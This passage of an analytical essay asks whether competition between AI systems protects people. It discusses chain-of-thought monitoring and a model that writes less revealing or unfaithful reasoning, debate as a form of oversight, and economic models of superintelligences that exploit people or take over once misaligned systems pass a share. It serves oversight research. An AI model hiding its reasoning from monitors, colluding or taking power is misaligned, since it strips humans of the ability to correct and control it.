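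Claude might also behave better because it recognised the test. Hiding the planted flaws among ordinary inspection work, which the developers already have plenty of, would make that less likely. The developers would have to let a competitor's model see some of their code, or agree on an outside laboratory that could run both models. The researchers would also have to repeat the test with each new generation, because a new model may not report its rivals even if its predecessor did.

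## Whether rivalry protects people who cannot follow what the systems do

In the experiment with rival inspectors, researchers would know where they had hidden the flaws. Once AI systems do work that no person can check, nobody will have that knowledge. Brin expects rival systems to keep restraining one another even then. If he is right, people would still need some way to benefit from the rivalry, either by learning the truth from systems that expose one another's lies or by having something the systems compete to get.

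### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers call this text the chain of thought, and it is one of the few ways to find out why a model did something. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads it for signs of cheating or sabotage. In mid-2025, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues co-wrote a paper that called this monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

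OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave Astra a task and then asked a monitor a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had changed its answer. The monitor generally did worse with Astra than with Sol when it could read the chain of thought, and better when it saw only the model's actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to Astra writing shorter reasoning that left out the evidence the monitor needed. In one set of health questions, longer reasoning didn't close the gap. A patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a justification that looked independent of that opinion.

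Astra is also much better than Sol and GPT-5.5 at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI told the models to follow rules there, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra complied in 60.9 percent of cases, Sol in 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 in 1.7 percent. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it to think about anything else. Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

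Astra did this on request, so the test is weak evidence of how it behaves without such instructions. In other tests, OpenAI found that Astra respected security limits more often than Sol, and saw no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning in ordinary text. *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that the model is harder to monitor but calls some of the reassuring claims unjustified, including the one about hidden reasoning. OpenAI has promised not to let monitoring decline beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment holds up in unfamiliar situations.

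The monitor in the main tests was GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI was already relying on one of its models to monitor another. A competitor's model could do this instead, which would help if it detected things that Sol missed. But even an independent monitor can't find evidence that Astra never wrote down.

### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how smart AI may become relative to people. In their essay "People must remain in control of the future", they argued that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold.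 Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they called on other leading developers to make the same commitment, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

They would measure AI progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is

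(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for shared measures of AI progress eight days earlier. He acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity also doesn't measure how easy a model is to follow. Two models could predict text equally well while one explained its reasoning fully and the other wrote down almost none of it. Altman and Brockman therefore need a separate test of monitorability, which they want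 the first threshold to focus on. They haven't said where that threshold should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* quotes Altman and Brockman as still wanting a competitive industry "in which many companies can succeed". But they don't expect competition alone to produce limits on superintelligence. They said that OpenAI's pause in September hurt its competitive position, and that OpenAI had no way of knowing whether its competitors followed similar standards.

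Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his own plan a few hours earlier. He wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed outsiders test models and block their training or release. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor.

### How a weaker judge could use stronger rivals

Altman and Brockman want to keep AI systems within human understanding. A much older proposal would let people use systems they can no longer understand. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, suggested training two AI systems to argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

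The judge doesn't have to know everything the debaters know. Suppose the claim that a bridge is safe depends on ten smaller claims, each of those depends on ten more, and so on for six levels. A full check would cover a million basic facts. But if the bridge is unsafe, an honest debater can point to a false claim among the first ten, then to a false one among the ten beneath it. After six such steps, the judge has to check only one fact, such as the thickness of a bolt.

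Irving and his co-authors proved an idealised version of this. A judge who can only check short proofs can settle problems in the class NP. The same judge, hearing a debate between perfect players, can settle every problem in PSPACE, which most computer scientists think is a much larger class. PSPACE includes working out who would win from a given position in many board games.

Real debaters aren't perfect, so the proposal also assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may not always be true. A dishonest debater could present a million-step argument with a mistake in one step. If neither side can find the mistake, the honest debater can only insist that there must be one. Beth Barnes and Christiano described such "obfuscated arguments" in 2020, after running debates between people. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution. One debater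 splits the claim into parts, and the other only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true. The method doesn't work for claims that depend on tiny differences in those estimates.

In most experiments, the debaters can see something that the judge can't. Akbir Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), had language models read a short story and argue about it in front of a judge who couldn't read it. The judge could see which of the debaters' quotations came from the story. Julian Michael and colleagues ran a similar test with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), and compared debate with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In Irving's original experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels, which the debaters chose.

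| Study | Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Image program | 59% (random pixels) | 89% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% (one adviser) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% (no help) | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Weaker language models | 48% (no help) | 76% |

Khan's judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, which the theory predicts if persuasion helps the truth more than it helps lies.

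But all these judges were missing information, whereas people facing a superintelligence would also be less able to reason about it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both disadvantages in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Debate beat a single adviser on every kind of task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the judge lacked a text that the debaters could read, but gave mixed results on other tasks.

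*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, estimates how often oversight succeeds as the gap in ability between the overseer and a stronger system widens. They rated models on the Elo scale used for chess players, where a gap of 400 points gives the stronger player odds of ten to one. At that gap, they estimated that oversight would succeed 52 percent of the time in a debate game, but only 10 percent of the time in a game about finding a hidden flaw in code. The second figure is especially relevant to proposals that rely on rivals to catch one another's sabotage.

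Debate rewards honesty only when judges are right more than half the time. A debater arguing for the truth scores 2*a* − 1 on average, where *a* is the judges' accuracy, a win counts as 1 and a loss counts as −1. Khan's human judges were right 88 percent of the time, which gives an average score of 0.76. At 45 percent accuracy, the average would be −0.1, and training would reward lying.

Debaters are rivals only because their trainer makes one lose whenever the other wins. Competing companies' systems, by contrast, share some interests. Cedar and Maple, the imaginary purchasing systems, each gain by exposing the other's false invoices, but neither gains by telling a hospital that it doesn't need either of them. The hospital could hire a third system to argue that it needs neither, and pay it only if it wins the argument. Even then, all three could miss the same problem, because today's models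 often share blind spots.

### When people can move to a rival

People who can't follow a system's reasoning may still notice how it treats them, and leave for one that treats them better. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) worked out when this would protect them. Thompson assumes a superintelligence that doesn't care about people and wants as much zinc as possible to make paperclips. People produce the zinc and can't punish the system, but other equally strong superintelligences control neighbouring areas.

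The system can steal all the zinc, or it can skim, taking less so that people stay. If it steals, people move some of their production to a rival that takes less from them. Call the system's income from stealing *S*, its income from skimming *T*, and its income after people have left *s*. With *d* again as the discount factor, the two choices are worth

stealing: *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*)

skimming: *T*/(1 − *d*).

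The system therefore skims if

*d* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

Suppose the system would get 100 by stealing, 40 each period by skimming, and 10 each period after people left. It would skim if *d* were at least 0.67. If people could move only a little of their production, so that the system still got 35 each period after they left, *d* would have to be at least 0.92. The threat to leave therefore works best if people can take most of their production with them.

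Thompson gets the same formula for a superintelligence with no rivals. People produce less after being robbed, so a patient system taxes them instead. Rivals help people mainly by giving them somewhere better to go after a theft. Thompson also considers a system that will deal with people only once. People can produce just enough to live on, which leaves the system almost nothing to steal, and offer to make more if it pays in advance. If trading is worth 50 to the system and ignoring them is worth 40, it pays as long as it values the next period at least 80 percent as much as this one.

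Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the system nor leave it, and the system is impatient. The other outcomes in which people can't punish the system aren't especially good for them either. In the skimming case, people forever hand over part of what they produce and get nothing in return. Thompson compares a dominant superintelligence to a rational autocrat, or even to a slave-owner who keeps slaves healthy because healthy slaves work better.

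Training systems to care only about the near future could make them less likely to collude but more dangerous if they gained power. In Keppo's pricing experiments, short-term sellers stopped colluding, but Thompson warns that a powerful system trained this way would be more likely to take everything at once.

### When the systems no longer need people

Thompson's people have zinc. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks what happens as AI systems learn to manage without anything people supply. Mohseni's paper came out in November 2026. It uses a model in which people and an AI system divide one unit of resources, with people getting a share *x*. The system doesn't care about them. If they cooperate, its output is proportional to 1 − *x*. Without them, it keeps all the resources but works at only a fraction *θ* of full productivity, so its output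 is proportional to *θ*. It therefore agrees to a deal only if

1 − *x* > *θ*, or *x* < 1 − *θ*.

Suppose people need 20 percent of the resources to be as well off as before AI and 10 percent to go on working at all, and would end up with less than 10 percent without a deal. A single system with all the bargaining power would offer them 10 percent. Rival systems competing for their help would bid more, up to the full value of that help.

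| Productivity without people (*θ*) | Offer from one dominant system | Highest bid from rivals | Are people as well off as before with rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 50% | Yes |
| 70% | 10% | 30% | Yes |
| 85% | 10% | 15% | No |
| 100% | No deal | No deal | No |

In the first two rows, rivalry determines whether people lose or gain from AI. In the last two it can't, however many rivals there are, because the full value of people's help is less than what they need. Mohseni writes that competition can raise the price of human work but "does not create demand for what humans supply." Making the systems more capable doesn't change the limit, because it raises their output with and without people in the same proportion.

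Competition can fail to protect a group once demand for its work disappears. American farmers competed with one another before and after they bought tractors, but the number of horses and mules fell by more than half because farmers no longer needed them.

Thompson and Mohseni disagree mainly about whether people will still have something the systems need. Thompson expects that they will because of comparative advantage, since even a system that could make zinc better than people might have more valuable uses for its processing power. Mohseni accepts that comparative advantage could keep *θ* below 100 percent, but adds that people's help would also have to be worth more than the share they need. Feeding people, housing them and supplying them with energy might take more resources than their work was worth to a system.

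Thompson and Mohseni also use different standards. Thompson asks whether people avoid complete ruin, while Mohseni asks whether they do better than before AI. If a superintelligence kept taking part of what people have forever, the outcome could meet Thompson's standard but not Mohseni's.

Thompson briefly considers a system that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, but if it needed nothing they had, it is unclear what they would pay with. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, limits his bargaining model to AI of roughly human-level power for a similar reason. A much more powerful AI may see no reason to bargain with people, just as people don't negotiate with ants before stepping on an anthill.

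The ability to do damage also gives people leverage. If they could destroy a fraction *γ* of a system's potential output, the system would accept any deal that left them with less than 1 − *θ* + *γ*. But this leverage shrinks if the system's potential output grows and the damage they can do stays the same. If they could destroy 10 units, *γ* would be 10 percent when the system could produce 100 units, but only 0.1 percent when it could produce 10,000.

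Rivalry can also hurt people when they are the ones competing. If a system can buy what it needs from any of several similar groups of people, the groups undercut one another until none is better off than it would be without a deal. A group that controls something scarce, such as advanced chips, keeps its bargaining power, but everyone else depends on how that group treats them.

Mohseni concludes that once people have lost their leverage, only the AI system's alignment can keep them as well off as before. If the system's goals can never be satisfied, it would have to care about people more and more as it became more productive, because it would give up more by leaving them any given share. This problem would be much smaller if the system could reach its goals with modest resources.

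### Losing influence without a conspiracy

People could also lose control while every company and AI system followed the law. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described how in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his story, companies hand more and more of their management to AI systems because those that do grow faster. These companies begin to trade mostly with one another. Their boards can't follow what the companies are doing, but profits are rising and nobody wants to fall behind by slowing down. Eventually the companies use up land, water and other resources that people need and machines don't.

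Nobody in this story plans the outcome, and stopping one company wouldn't prevent it because a competitor would take its place. Suppose companies that keep people in charge grow by 5 percent a year and fully automated ones grow by 10 percent. If the two groups start at the same size, the automated companies make up 72 percent of the total after 20 years and 91 percent after 50.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument to governments and culture in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that institutions have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. A government that gets most of its money by taxing AI companies has less reason to keep voters content, much as some oil-rich states answer to their citizens less than other states do. These changes could reinforce one another, for example if AI companies used their wealth to influence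 the laws that govern them.

Rivalry drives the process in both accounts. If a breakup created more competitors, each might find it harder to keep slow human managers in charge. A monopoly could keep them without falling behind a rival, but its owners might prefer not to.

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, disagreed with Critch, arguing that looking after people would take very little of a rich AI economy's output. Systems aligned with people could therefore compete almost as well as any others, and could warn their owners about what was happening. If concern for people cut annual growth from 10 percent to 9.9 percent, the companies that ignored them would make up just 51 percent of the total after 50 years. Critch replied that even a small advantage could matter early on, when companies that pursue only power might quickly outcompete the rest. So it matters a great deal whether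 protecting people means giving up a little output or waiting for them to approve every decision.

Another reply is that people could live on what they own. The economist Robin Hanson thinks law could protect human property even if AI systems did all the work. If the economy grew a hundredfold, a tax of 1 percent would raise as much as the whole economy produces today. This would help even people who owned no shares in AI companies, but only if the government still wanted to collect and distribute the tax, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. Mohseni adds that somebody has to enforce property law. If an AI system does so, people depend on that system's alignment.

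Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that a system that doesn't need people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees, provided the system can get what it wants without taking anything people use. But it might legally outbid people for land and energy.

These arguments come from models and stories, so they can't show how likely the outcome is. Mohseni suggests tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems need still comes from people. That might reveal a loss of human influence earlier than tests of the systems' abilities would.

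### If ten systems each have a 10 percent chance of being aligned

If people end up depending on AI systems' goodwill, having several systems gives them more chances of finding it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. Humanity then has a 10 percent chance of a good ruler if one system defeats all the others, whereas if many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side.

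With ten systems whose chances are independent, the probability that at least one is aligned is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent.

But the probability that at least one is misaligned is

1 − 0.1¹⁰,

which falls short of certainty by one in ten billion. Whether ten systems are safer than one therefore depends on whether one aligned system can do more to protect people than nine misaligned ones can do to harm them.

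Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think several systems would be safer than one. People might survive as members of a coalition, as small countries do, even if most of the systems were misaligned. But people could also die as bystanders in a long war between superintelligences. If such wars were common enough, a single system with a 10 percent chance of being aligned might be safer.

Mohseni's model is less favourable to a lone protector. Suppose aligned systems leave people 20 percent of their resources while misaligned ones keep everything and so grow faster. Monitors can stop the misaligned ones from spreading if the average penalty is more than 20 percent. If the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, though, they catch fewer offenders as more of them become misaligned. When an entirely honest set of monitors would impose an average penalty of 40 percent, the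 tipping point is

1 − 0.2/0.4 = 50 percent.

Above that share, the misaligned systems take over. If all ten systems are equally large, the chance that fewer than half are misaligned is about 1 in 6,800. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

The ten systems probably wouldn't be independent, because developers use similar data and training methods. In the most extreme case, either all ten have the same flaw or none does. The table also shows a mixture, in which the extreme case and full independence each have a 50 percent chance.

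| | Independent | Mixture | Always the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one aligned | 65% | 38% | 10% |
| All ten aligned | 1 in 10 billion | 5% | 10% |

Shared errors remove most of the benefit of having ten systems if one aligned system is enough to protect people. They help if one misaligned system is enough to destroy people, because they are the only realistic way for all ten to be aligned, but a single system would then serve people just as well. Making each system more likely to be aligned would help in both cases. Ten independent systems would each need about a 99 percent chance of being aligned to give a 90 percent chance that all ten were.

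Even if one of the ten systems were aligned, people would have to work out which one. The other nine could also claim to be aligned, and people who couldn't follow any of the systems' reasoning would have a 10 percent chance of guessing correctly. The aligned system could try to expose the others in a debate, but this would help only if lies were harder to defend than the truth.
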